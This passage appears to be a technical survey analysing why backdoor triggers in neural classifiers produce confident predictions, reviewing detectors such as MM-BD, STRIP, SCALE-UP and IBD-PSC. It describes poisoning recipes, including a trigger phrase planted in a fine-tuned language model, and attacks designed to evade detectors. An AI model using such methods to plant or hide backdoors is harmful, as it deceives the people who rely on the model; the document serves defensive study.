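These measurements used optimised inputs, but the target logit also rises on real images. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) plots the target logit against the highest other logit for 2,000 test images outside the target class. With the trigger added, the target logit was higher for all 2,000. This confirms that the margin is positive on real triggered images, but not that it is larger than the usual margin on clean ones.

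### How often the target class stands out

For the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-18 networks for each type of attack. They counted a detection only if MM-BD raised an alarm and identified the correct target class.

| Trigger | Detected, one source class | Detected, all other classes as sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern, every second pixel changed by 3/255 | 86.7% | 90.0% |
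| One pixel changed by 75/255 | 83.3% | 100% |
| 3×3 patch of random noise | 90.0% | 100% |
| 3×3 patch of a single colour | 76.7% | 100% |
| 3×3 noise patch blended at 20% opacity | 86.7% | 100% |

The method raised false alarms on 4 of 30 clean networks (13.3%). With ten classes, it has only nine values for estimating what is normal. It raised no false alarms on the clean networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have more classes. In a separate test, it flagged most of the successful clean-label, warping and input-aware attacks.

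For every trigger, detection was lower with one source class than with all other classes as sources, although the number of poisoned samples was the same in both cases. We would expect this from the linear argument. The trigger has to favor the target class over every source class by 2τ, but it may favor the target much less over the remaining classes. With only one source class, the maximum margin can therefore be smaller, because it is measured against the strongest rival.

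The group also trained five networks with differential privacy, which limits the influence of single training examples by clipping their gradients and adding noise. The attack success rate was 88%. The maximum margins of all classes were significantly smaller than in ordinary networks, but MM-BD still detected all five backdoors. The target class's margin can therefore be abnormal without being large in absolute terms. This pattern evidently does not require a perfect fit, since the networks classified only 58% of clean test images correctly.

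### Backdoors that do not stand out

A backdoor can work without an outlying maximum margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating an attacker who controls training and knows the detector, MM-BD. The attacker fine-tunes the network on the poisoned data while lowering the target class's maximum margin and raising those of the other classes. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 88.75% and an attack success rate of 96.04%, and MM-BD did not detect the backdoor. One epoch of this fine-tuning took 642 minutes, while all of ordinary training took 35 minutes.

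Ordinary poisoning can also evade MM-BD. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested it on harder cases, using the lowest poisoning rates that still gave success rates of around 90%. Against attacks on a single source class of CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 66% of the noise patches, 68% of the single-pixel triggers, 52% of the blended patches and 32% of the chessboard patterns.

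They also designed an attack that limits the trigger's effect on other classes. The attacker stamps and relabels images from the source class as usual, but also stamps an equal number of images from other classes and leaves their labels correct. In the linear model, when an image from one of these other classes, k, is stamped, its logit for k must still exceed its logit for the target by at least τ, so the trigger's contribution against k cannot exceed k's original lead minus τ. For the noise patch, this reduced the share of stamped images from non-source classes classified as the target from 54% to 25%, while the success rate on the source class stayed at 92%. MM-BD's detection rate fell from 66% to 40% for the noise patch and from 32% to zero for the chessboard pattern.

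The least favourable results for MM-BD come from Yu and colleagues, who tested it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks with a much wider range of architectures and attacks. Most of the attacks had success rates above 90%, and the researchers re-tuned MM-BD's threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. It detected 38.67% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 21.43% of the clean networks. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 33.33% and 28.79%, so an alarm was only slightly more likely for a backdoored network than for a clean one. Yu's group was promoting a rival detector, but its results differ too much from the original ones to ignore. An outlying maximum margin is common in the setups that Wang's group studied, but it is apparently not a general property of successful backdoors.

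### Large margins without a planted backdoor

Class imbalance can also give a class an unusually large maximum margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in each class except "truck", which had more. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. Relabelling also adds images to a backdoor's target class, so the researchers tested a poisoned training set balanced at 4,000 samples per class. The target class was still an extreme outlier, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

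They also trained a clean network with an extra loss term that rewarded a large maximum margin for one class. It classified 91.42% of test images correctly, yet MM-BD raised an alarm with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. Nobody would normally train a network this way, but the result shows that a large maximum margin can exist without poisoning.

Some classes have natural features so uniform that they work like triggers. Networks that classify point clouds (sets of points describing a three-dimensional shape) can contain such natural backdoors, where a universal pattern that nobody planted changes their predictions. MM-BD correctly identified 8 of 10 clean point-cloud networks and 7 of 10 attacked ones. For speech-command networks, it correctly identified all 10 clean and all 10 attacked ones.

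A class may be easy to recognise even without a universal pattern. Yang, Miller and Kesidis explain the problem with a linear model in which each class's weights are a weighted sum of its training samples, including a poisoned sample for the target class. If all inputs have length one, the highest logit a class can reach is the length of its weight vector. In an invented example, an easy class has a weight vector of length 5. The target class's weight vector has length 3 along its natural features and 2 in a perpendicular direction contributed by the trigger, for a total length of √13, or about 3.6. The easy class can reach a higher logit, so it looks more suspicious than the real target.

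Their remedy, class subspace orthogonalization, searches only among inputs perpendicular to a class's clean training samples. In the example, the highest logit is then 0 for the easy class and 2 for the target class. Deep networks don't separate classes this cleanly, so they use a penalty instead of a strict rule. With ten clean images per class, they identify the features the network relies on for that class, then penalise optimised inputs whose features in the last convolutional layer point in a similar direction.

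Adding the penalty to MM-BD raised the detection of single-source attacks on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 96% for noise patches and from 32% to 78% for chessboard patterns. The share of clean networks that passed the test rose from 86% to 96%. This suggests that in many of the missed cases the trigger left a strong signal, but natural features masked it. Measurements on triggered images also suggest that the trigger signal and natural features are largely separate. In networks attacked with the noise patch, the average similarity between triggered images and clean target images was 0.32 in the last convolutional layer, compared with 0.56 among the clean target images.

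Natural features can be an even bigger problem in language. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative samples and labelled those samples positive. The trigger's success rate was 100%. They then ranked about 30,000 words and word fragments by how far each one moved the probabilities towards "positive" when added to a negative review. "Effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th. The full trigger phrase did not rank highly among three-token phrases either. The score uses probabilities rather than logits, so saturation could hide some differences, but the result shows that a trigger need not have the largest margin to succeed every time. After they added a version of the orthogonalization penalty, "seriously" rose to second place.

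### Widening the margin on clean images

If a trigger succeeds by overcoming the true class's lead, a larger lead should make it fail. Yang, Xu and colleagues turn this into a defence called Logit-Margin Repulsion. They first identify the likely target class by training the network to misclassify a few clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. The class that then has the highest average log-probability is the suspect. They fine-tune the network on clean images from the other classes with the penalty

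max(0, z_t − max_{j≠t} z_j + m),

where z_t is the suspected class's logit. The penalty is zero once another class leads the suspect by at least m. Fine-tuning also omits the usual loss on the suspected class and adds a small general margin for the true class. Afterwards they remove the features whose weights for the suspected class changed most, and briefly retrain the network on clean images. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 96.80% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy from 95.55% to 95.03%.

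To isolate the effect of the required margin m, they varied it without the general margin:

| Fine-tuning on clean images | Attack success, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, vision transformer on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 92.70% | 93.09% |
| m = 1 | 69.57% | 83.82% |
| m = 2 | 42.77% | 21.36% |
| m = 5 | 35.97% | 2.91% |
| m = 10 | 4.84% | 3.36% |

Requiring a larger margin mostly lowered the success rate, as the argument predicts, but the margin against the suspected class is not the only factor. Omitting the loss on that class and requiring a general margin of just 0.5 for the true class cut the success rate to 9.83% on the ResNet but left it at 64.91% on the vision transformer. Fine-tuning can also weaken the trigger's own contribution, because it changes the weights the trigger depends on.

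The effect of wider margins also depends on when the network learns them. If it learned them while still training on poisoned samples, τ would grow, and the trigger's required contribution would grow with it. The clean fine-tuning includes no poisoned samples, so nothing trains the network to increase the trigger's contribution to match the wider margins.

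## The trigger as a dominant shortcut

An attacker usually wants one trigger to work on every image. Such a trigger is dominant, meaning it determines the prediction regardless of what else the image contains.

Dominance describes a trigger's effect across many images, while confidence describes a single prediction, and either can occur without the other. Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger for class 5 on an 8, a 3, a 1 and a 0. If the logit margins of class 5 are 10, 9, −2 and −4, the network predicts class 5 with near certainty for the 8 and the 3, but the trigger is not dominant because another class has a higher logit on the 1 and the 0. If all four margins are 1, the trigger is dominant on these images, although the confidence may be as low as 0.23.

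In a linear model, a dominant trigger also produces confident predictions, because a trigger strong enough to flip the hardest images gives the target class a larger margin than it needs on the rest. A deep network could reach the same success rate by ignoring the rest of the image whenever the trigger is present. The target class could then have the same small margin on every image, and any near-certainty would have to come from the cross-entropy loss, which favors larger margins. Dominance therefore helps explain saturation only if the trigger outweighs the other evidence rather than suppressing it.

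### Why a trigger becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a simple feature that lets a classifier predict the training label without using the content that should determine it. A patch trigger is an extreme case because it looks the same in every poisoned sample, and every poisoned sample has the target label. Natural features are much less regular. Photographs of aeroplanes differ in colour, angle and background, and no single pattern of pixels occurs in all of them.

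The trigger's regularity helps the network learn it because training adds up the updates from many samples. If 500 poisoned samples all push the weights in the same direction, the total push is 500 times that of one sample. If 500 images push in unrelated directions, their pushes mostly cancel, and the total is about √500, or 22, times that of one sample. Updates from the natural features of a class fall between these two cases.

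Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a model small enough to solve exactly. Clean inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, adds the same vector αv to each input and relabels it as the target class. The vector v has length one, so α is the strength of the trigger. The classifier is a single neuron with a linear part and a squared part:

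f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

Here u is the direction the squared part responds to, β is its weight and c is a constant. If u stays frozen at a random direction in a high-dimensional space, it is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so the squared part barely responds to the trigger and training gives it almost no weight. The poisoned samples also tilt the linear weights w toward the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger moves an input a distance α in that direction, so whether the attack succeeds depends on πα².

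If u can turn towards the trigger, the squared part becomes a trigger detector. The weight on this squared feature grows with πα², and the trigger raises the feature in proportion to α², so the deciding quantity becomes πα⁴. An attacker who cuts the number of poisoned samples by a factor of 100 therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the frozen neuron, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a neuron that learns its own feature.

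The exact solution sets u to the ideal direction by hand. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together, u reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger. They also trained larger networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. At every poisoning rate, a weaker trigger was enough when the networks could adapt their features.

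This explains why training readily turns a weak, regular pattern into a feature of its own, but not why predictions saturate. The model is trained with squared error, which pulls the output towards +1 or −1 and penalises the overshooting that cross-entropy rewards. The attack success rate also levels off at the same value below 100% with or without feature learning.

### The strongest feature in the data

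Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat the trigger as one feature among many. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears, and measure its strength by the effect of one more training example. Let g(k) be the average margin of the given label on unseen images with the feature, when k training images have that feature. The strength at k is

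s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training picture of it quickly improves the network's accuracy on that breed, while another picture with sky in it changes very little.

To measure a trigger's strength, researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and grouped the networks by the number of poisoned images in their half. The margin on unseen poisoned images rose steadily with that number, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

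The detection method of Khaddaj and colleagues assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by equally many training images. They argue that the target class has a low margin on triggered images when the training set contains no poisoned samples and a high margin when it contains all of them, so at some number k in between, one more sample must make a large difference. This shows that an effective trigger is strong at some k, but not that every natural feature is weaker, or that the trigger is strong at the k where the defender measures it. They answer the first objection by saying that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first. Natural features can be stronger in some sense. For example, in the film-review classifier of Li and colleagues, the word "effective" shifted predictions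 more than any single word of the planted phrase.

They checked the assumption in eight settings, four with relabelled images and four with clean labels. Starting from the known set of poisoned samples, they computed how strongly the trigger affected each training image and tested whether this score separated poisoned images from clean ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was between 0.970 and 0.999 in seven settings but only 0.609 in the eighth, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images. The networks in that setting trained on half of the data, which already contained so many poisoned samples that adding more did not change the margin. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

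The eighth setting also shows that a trigger can be dominant with almost no measured strength. A network trained on all of that data classified only 12.92% of triggered images correctly, so the trigger overrode almost everything else, yet its measured strength at half the data was essentially zero. Strength measures how much the network can still gain from another example, which is little once it has fully learned the trigger.

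Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone, so every poisoned picture was a plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat in a hat. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the prediction towards "cat". ImageNet also has triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image can make a network predict "tennis ball". If planted and natural shortcuts work alike, saturation must come from properties that a natural feature could share, such as regularity and a perfect match with the label, rather than from the attacker's intent.

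### The shift in feature space

If a trigger outweighs the other evidence, it should push the internal features of different images in roughly the same direction. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) estimated this push as the difference between the average features of correctly classified images with and without the trigger, which they call the backdoor direction. When they multiplied it by the weights of the last layer, the entry for the target class was large and positive and the others were small.

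They then moved the images' features along this direction without changing the images themselves. For 100 random CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the average probability of the target class started at about 7%. It reached about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger would normally move the features, and nearly 100% at the full distance. Moving the features to 150% of that distance made no further visible difference.

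Predictions flipped between about 30% and 70% of the way through the shift, depending on the image, but every image ended with a high probability of the target class. This fits the idea that a fixed trigger shifts easy images further than needed to flip their predictions. If a prediction flips after 30% of the shift, the remaining 70% keeps adding to the target class's margin when the last layer is linear. The result therefore suggests that the trigger outweighs the image's content rather than suppressing it, at least when the trigger is a patch.

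Any other change to the image that causes the same shift should also activate the backdoor. Abad and colleagues searched for such alternative triggers by optimising for both a high target probability and features aligned with the backdoor direction. They changed each pixel by at most 32/255. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the alternative triggers succeeded on 99.8% of images for the patch backdoor and on 100% for WaNet, whose own warp succeeded on only 60.3%. A defence that fine-tunes the network with the help of a clean one cut the original triggers' success rate to 7–10%, but newly optimised alternatives still succeeded on 63–85% of images.

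These success rates are weaker evidence than the experiment on the features themselves. For the patch backdoor, ordinary targeted perturbations of the same size, optimized without any reward for following the backdoor direction, also succeeded on 99.9% of images. Abad and colleagues point out that such a perturbation may reach the target class by imitating its natural features. Each alternative trigger is also tailored to a single image, while the same original patch works on nearly all images.

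When images were perturbed without aiming for a particular class, the target class was among the least common results. This suggests that the backdoor region is not close to most clean images and that the trigger has to move an image a long way to reach it. The trigger also seems to move images away from the target class's natural features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis found that triggered images had low similarity to clean target images in deep layers, and that for most attacks the similarity was lower there than in early layers. The exceptions were an input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels.

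### Changing the rest of the image

The most direct test of dominance is to keep the trigger and change everything else. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) approximates this by blending the suspect image with many random clean images. If a dominant trigger is present, the model should predict the target class for every blend. Otherwise, the prediction should depend on the clean image.

In an MNIST example, researchers stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training digits and relabelled them as 7s. The trigger's success rate was 99.86%. They then blended each test digit separately with 1,000 random digits. The network classified every blend of a stamped 0 or 3 as a 7, but its predictions varied when the same digits had no stamp.

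STRIP flags an image when the entropy of the classifier's predictions for it is too low. Gao and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of clean inputs, and STRIP then missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. They also found thresholds for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB that produced no errors of either kind.

The score averages the entropy of the softmax output over all the blends, so it reflects both the trigger's dominance and the network's confidence. If the target class ranked first in every blend with a probability of only 0.3, the triggered image could score as high as a clean one. A clean image could also score low if the network assigned each blend to a different class with near-certainty. The low scores of triggered images are thus evidence that the network keeps predicting the target class, and by a wide margin, even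 when another image covers half the picture.

*STRIP* concentrates on triggers that work on images of any class, but its test misses even some of those. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a rival method, reports that the network no longer assigned some blends of a triggered and a clean image to the target class. It assigned some of these blends to a third class that matched neither image. For some backdoored networks on GTSRB and Fashion-MNIST, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

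If a triggered image is blended with other images and the classifier still predicts the target class every time, the trigger is dominant. A changed prediction is ambiguous, because either the second image's evidence for another class outweighed the trigger or blending faded the trigger too much. At half strength, a patch may still work when a faint overlay does not.

### Small changes near a triggered image

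Adding random noise is a milder test. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee et al., 2020) makes 250 noisy copies of an image and records only the predicted class of each. Its measure, W, is the entropy of the distribution of predicted classes across the copies. W is zero when every copy gets the same class, however narrowly that class wins. Unlike STRIP's score, it therefore measures a prediction's stability separately from its confidence.

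Grosse and colleagues found that predictions were more stable near triggered images than near clean ones, even though a triggered image differs from its clean version by only a few pixels. In a Fashion-MNIST network whose trigger worked 99% of the time, W was much lower for triggered images than for clean ones, especially with weak noise. A pattern the network had never trained on did not have this effect. Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks, W fell as the trigger's success rate rose, with a correlation of −0.77. These networks classified only about 60% of clean images correctly, because the researchers had stopped training early to avoid overfitting, so the stability does not depend on a close fit to the clean data.

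They also used Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, to construct a small pattern for each class that sends every image to that class. Predictions around images with these patterns were as stable as those around images with real triggers, even in clean networks, where nobody had planted a trigger. This agrees with the view of Khaddaj's group that planted and natural triggers are hard to tell apart.

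Noise is a weak test of dominance because it adds no evidence for any particular class. If an image has a large margin, some noise will not change its prediction, whatever produced the margin. Stability under noise could therefore result from high confidence rather than cause it.

The same problem affects measurements of how fast the outputs change near a triggered image, since a saturated probability stays flat even while the logits change quickly. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024) avoid this by measuring the smallest change to the trigger's own pixels that alters the prediction. They call the average of this distance over many triggered images the trigger effective radius. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, those with a larger radius were easier for Neural Cleanse to detect (r² = 0.60), and networks often tolerated more noise on the trigger than on the features of ordinary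 classes.

A large radius means that the network accepts many variants of the trigger, but not that the trigger overrides the content of the image, because the measurement keeps that content fixed. Zhu and colleagues also made networks whose outputs changed much faster around triggered inputs, and the backdoor still worked. Slow change is therefore typical of existing attacks but not necessary for a successful one. A trigger can dominate every image and still stop working when its own pixels change slightly.

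### Scaling pixels and features

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all of an image's pixel values by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum pixel value. It then scores the image by the share of these brightened copies that keep the original prediction. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, average confidence in the original prediction fell with brightening, whether or not the images contained a trigger. In backdoored networks, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. This held for both a 4×4 patch and ISSBA, an attack that uses a neural network to hide a different faint pattern in each image.

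STRIP blends the input with another image, which dilutes the input's content, while SCALE-UP brightens the input and keeps the trigger and content together. This difference matters when a trigger works on only one source class, because the trigger then needs that class's content to work. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC for such an attack was 0.617, while SCALE-UP's was 0.971. A trigger can therefore score high on SCALE-UP without dominating the content.

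Detection also depends on how the images are changed. When Guo and colleagues replaced the brightening with random noise of increasing strength, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.939 for the patch trigger but fell to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. They suspect that the features of faint, image-wide triggers are less robust to noise. SCALE-UP can also fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, perhaps because the predictions for clean images in those datasets also stay the same under brightening.

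*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) changes the network rather than the image. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which bring each feature to a standard mean and spread, multiply it by a learned factor γ and add a learned constant β. Hou and colleagues multiplied γ and β by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and then including more and more of the earlier ones. They used a ResNet-18, which has 20 of these layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned.

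As more layers were scaled in a clean network, confidence in the original prediction fell at almost the same rate for images with and without a trigger. In networks backdoored with a patch, WaNet or BATT (which uses a spatial transformation as its trigger), confidence fell for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones. A detector based on this difference scales layers until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. It then averages the confidence in an image's original prediction over five scaled networks, each with one more scaled layer than the last, and flags the image if the average exceeds 0.9.

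They tested the detector on 13 attacks. For seven of them, they compared it with STRIP and SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.931 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| PhysicalBA (patch that varies in place and appearance) | 0.884 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Blended overlay | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| Input-aware trigger | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
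| ISSBA (hidden pattern, different for each image) | 0.364 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| BATT (spatial transformation) | 0.449 | 0.959 | 0.999 |

All figures are AUROCs. For four of the attacks, STRIP did slightly worse than guessing, so predictions on blends were, if anything, more uncertain for triggered images than for clean ones. The result depends on the dataset. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, STRIP reached 0.799 for the blended overlay and 0.768 for ISSBA. The two groups also report different results for SCALE-UP against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where Guo and colleagues had measured 0.918.

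The high scores of IBD-PSC show that the features of triggered images stay on the target class's side of the boundary when the network amplifies them. They do not show that faint triggers are dominant, because the method leaves the trigger and the image content intact and so never makes the trigger compete with new evidence. Amplifying only the penultimate features would not separate triggered from clean images, because it would multiply all the logits by the same factor, apart from their bias terms, and leave nearly every prediction the same. Clean predictions change because scaling several layers also alters the mix of features that reaches the final layer.

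Some of the stability may not come from the trigger. Hou and colleagues found that, depending on the attack, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 54–94% of clean images from the target class but only 19–29% of those from other classes. We would expect this if brightening pushed images in general towards the target class. A triggered image, already assigned to that class, would then keep its prediction even if the trigger did nothing to stabilise it.

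### What the kernel theorem requires

Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why triggered images keep their predictions when brightened. They replace the network with kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label and closer images have more weight. The weight of training image x_i for an input x is

K(x, x_i) = exp(−2γ‖x − x_i‖²),

where γ (unrelated to the batch-normalisation factor) sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The target class's probability is its share of the total weight.

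The proof runs as follows:

1. A triggered input matches the poisoned samples exactly in the trigger's pixels, but differs there from the clean images.
2. If the images are otherwise alike, the poisoned samples are closer on average and each has more weight.
3. If there are as many poisoned samples as clean ones, the poisoned samples together outweigh the clean ones.
4. The target class therefore has a probability of at least 0.5.
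5. The same holds after multiplying the input's pixels by n, provided that a certain term averages out to zero.

The third step requires half of the training data to be poisoned, but Guo and colleagues used poisoning rates of 5–10% in their experiments. They say the result also applies when the network overfits the poisoned samples, but the proof covers only equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples. The proof's conclusion is also weak, since a probability of 0.5 is far from saturation.

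The kernel model can give the target class a higher probability than the theorem guarantees. Let r be the weight of a typical poisoned sample divided by that of a typical clean image. At a poisoning rate of 10%, there are nine clean images for every poisoned one, so the target class has probability r / (r + 9) if we ignore its clean images. This exceeds 0.5 when r is above 9 and reaches 0.99 at r = 891. In the simplest case, r = exp(2γD²), where D is the distance between the trigger and the pixels it covers, so the probability reaches 0.99 when 2γD² is around 6.8. Predictions can therefore be nearly certain with few poisoned samples if the trigger is distinctive and the weights fall quickly with distance.

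The fifth step has a more serious problem. Suppose a dark trigger pixel has a value of 0.3 on images where that pixel is usually 0.8. Tripling the trigger pixel gives 0.9, which is closer to the clean value than to the poisoned one. Brightening the trigger therefore makes the input look less like the poisoned samples, and the term that the proof drops is large and negative. With a white trigger, the dropped term supports the theorem, so the argument is more convincing for some triggers than for others.

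Kernel regression also compares images by a fixed rule, whereas a deep network learns which features to compare. Seddik and Seddik's result suggests that this difference matters most at low poisoning rates, where a model with fixed features needs a much stronger trigger. A kernel argument may therefore overstate how strong a trigger has to be in a deep network.

### Why amplified features drift to the target class

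The theorem in *IBD-PSC* concerns the features inside the network. Hou and colleagues assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that the network picks the class whose cloud makes the features most likely. They also assume that the trigger is small enough to approximate its effect on the features as a simple shift. The argument has three steps:

1. The shift must take the features of any image into the target class, wherever they started.
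2. Comparing the target's Gaussian with that of another class c gives a quadratic expression whose leading coefficient is σ_t² − σ_c², the difference between their variances. For the target to win everywhere, this must be positive, so the target class has the widest cloud.
3. Far from all the clouds, the widest one gives the highest likelihood. Any features that become large enough therefore end up in the target class.

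If this is right, amplification sends clean images to the target class, while triggered images are already there and stay. But a backdoor can work without the second step's requirement that one class have a wider cloud of features than the other. Suppose a single feature averages 0 in the source class and 10 in the target class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The boundary is at 5, and a trigger that adds 10 moves practically every source image across it, even though the two clouds are equally wide. A wider cloud is necessary only if the trigger must also work for features that no image produces.

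The measurements support the predicted drift for only some attacks. In the WaNet network, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69.2% of clean target-class images and 8.2% of other clean images, so predictions for target-class images did tend to stay the same under scaling. In the BadNets network, it flagged only 0.2% of clean target-class images. Hou and colleagues report that, contrary to their expectations, scaling tended to shift predictions for clean target-class images to classes that are harder to learn. The theorem applies only to sufficiently large features, so the scaling may not have gone far enough, but in that case the theorem does not explain why the detector works so well on BadNets.

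The theorem also does not explain why triggered images have near-certain predictions before any scaling. The proof only requires the target class to be more likely than each of the others, so a bare majority would be enough. In the Gaussian model, certainty about the target class grows with the size of the features for both clean and triggered images. Triggered images would start out saturated if the trigger produced unusually large features, but the proof does not assume that it does.

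## Inflated activations and logits

If a trigger makes an image's features unusually large, the last layer can produce large gaps between logits, which softmax converts into a probability near 1 for one class. Several defences therefore cap the activations inside a network. The caps stop most triggers but not all, because a trigger can produce large logit gaps in more than one way.

### The parts of a logit difference

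Let ‖h‖ be the length of the penultimate features, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The difference between the logits of the target class t and a rival class j is

z_t − z_j = ‖h‖ · ‖w_t − w_j‖ · cos θ + (b_t − b_j),

where θ is the angle between the features and the difference of the two weight vectors. After training, the weights and constants are the same for every image. At test time a trigger can therefore change the logit difference only through the length of the features, their direction, or both.

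Suppose the constants are zero and the weight difference has length 2. A clean image has features of length 10, and their cosine with the weight difference is −0.25, so the logit difference is −5 and the source class leads. Doubling the length of the features changes the difference to −10, which only increases the confidence in the source class. The trigger has to turn the features to change the prediction. If it turns them until the cosine is 0.25, the target class leads by 5, and doubling their length raises this margin to 10. With ten classes and equal losing logits, the doubling raises the confidence from 0.943 to 0.9996.

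A trigger can also produce a margin of 10 with little change in feature length. Adding a shift of 7.5 to the original features in the direction of w_t − w_j raises the logit difference from −5 to 10 but increases the features' length only from 10 to 10.9, so nearly all of the gain comes from the change in angle.

The total length also doesn't show whether a few activations are extreme. For example, suppose 100 features all equal 1 on a clean image, and raising any of them by 1 adds 0.5 to the target class's margin.

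| Change to the features | Sum | Length | Largest activation | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| One feature rises by 10 | 110 | 14.8 | 11 | +5 |
| Every feature rises by 0.1 | 110 | 11 | 1.1 | +5 |

Both changes add 5 to the margin, but capping every activation at 2 would remove nine-tenths of the gain in the first case and none in the second.

The trigger can also increase the margin by switching off features that support the other classes, which lowers their logits, so the target logit need not be large.

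### How training enlarges them

For a poisoned sample, Yu and colleagues give the gradients of the cross-entropy loss as

∂L/∂w_t = −(1 − p_t)·h and ∂L/∂b_t = −(1 − p_t).

Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of the sample's features to the target class's weights and raises its constant. The features move too. If only the source class s and the target class have noticeable probability, the same calculation gives

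−∂L/∂h = (1 − p_t)·(w_t − w_s).

This pushes the earlier layers to shift the features along the weight difference, which first turns them towards the target class and then lengthens them. The loss never quite reaches zero, so these updates never stop entirely. *CUBA* (2025), which introduces a new attack, attributes overconfidence to the resulting growth of the target logit.

The part that grows most varies between networks. Yu and colleagues compared the last layers of several backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. In three networks where triggered and clean images had clearly separate features, the target class's weights were much larger than those of other classes. The ResNet-18 with a blended trigger also had separate features, and its target class had the largest constant, but that class's weights were not much larger. In two networks of a related design, attacked with BppAttack and ISSBA, the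 target class had an unusually long tail of low weights.

They argue that when a trigger has a large effect on the features, training aligns the target weights with that effect and enlarges them, and that when the effect is small, training adjusts a few weights or raises the constant. The pattern has exceptions, such as a GoogLeNet with a blended trigger that had the largest weights for the target class although its triggered and clean features overlapped. Weight distributions also indicate confidence only indirectly, because the margin depends on how the weights align with the features.

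### Extreme activations on triggered images

In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on GTSRB traffic signs with a small square as the trigger. They compared the last convolutional layer's activations on clean images and on the same images with the trigger added, using three measures: the sum of the activations, their length as a vector and the largest single value. The trigger raised the top of the range for all three, most of all for the largest value. This resembles the case in the table where one feature rises by 10.

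To test whether the inflated activations mattered, the researchers removed neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. They started at 32.3, the largest activation on clean images, and the attack success rate remained high. At a threshold of 7, it fell from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.91% to 95.21%. At 6, the attack success rate was 42.99%, but clean accuracy dropped to 91.38%.

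The strongly activated neurons therefore contributed to the attack, but more than half of its success remained after they were removed. One possible reason is that the same threshold was used for every neuron, although an activation of 6 may be ordinary for one neuron and extreme for another. The measurements also come from a layer well before AlexNet's logits, so these activations are not the penultimate features in the formula.

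In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in ResNet-18 networks that they had attacked on CIFAR-10 in 11 ways, including patches, warping and hidden patterns that differ from image to image. In the twelfth layer of each network, they used a tool for explaining predictions to find the 1% of neurons that mattered most for poisoned inputs. Across 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images, these neurons were much more active on the poisoned ones. In a clean network, adding a patch made no visible difference to activations.

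Choosing neurons by their importance for poisoned inputs favours neurons that respond strongly to the trigger. The clean network is a useful control because the same selection produced no difference there. But the comparison does not cover the other 99% of neurons or show whether the full feature vectors became longer.

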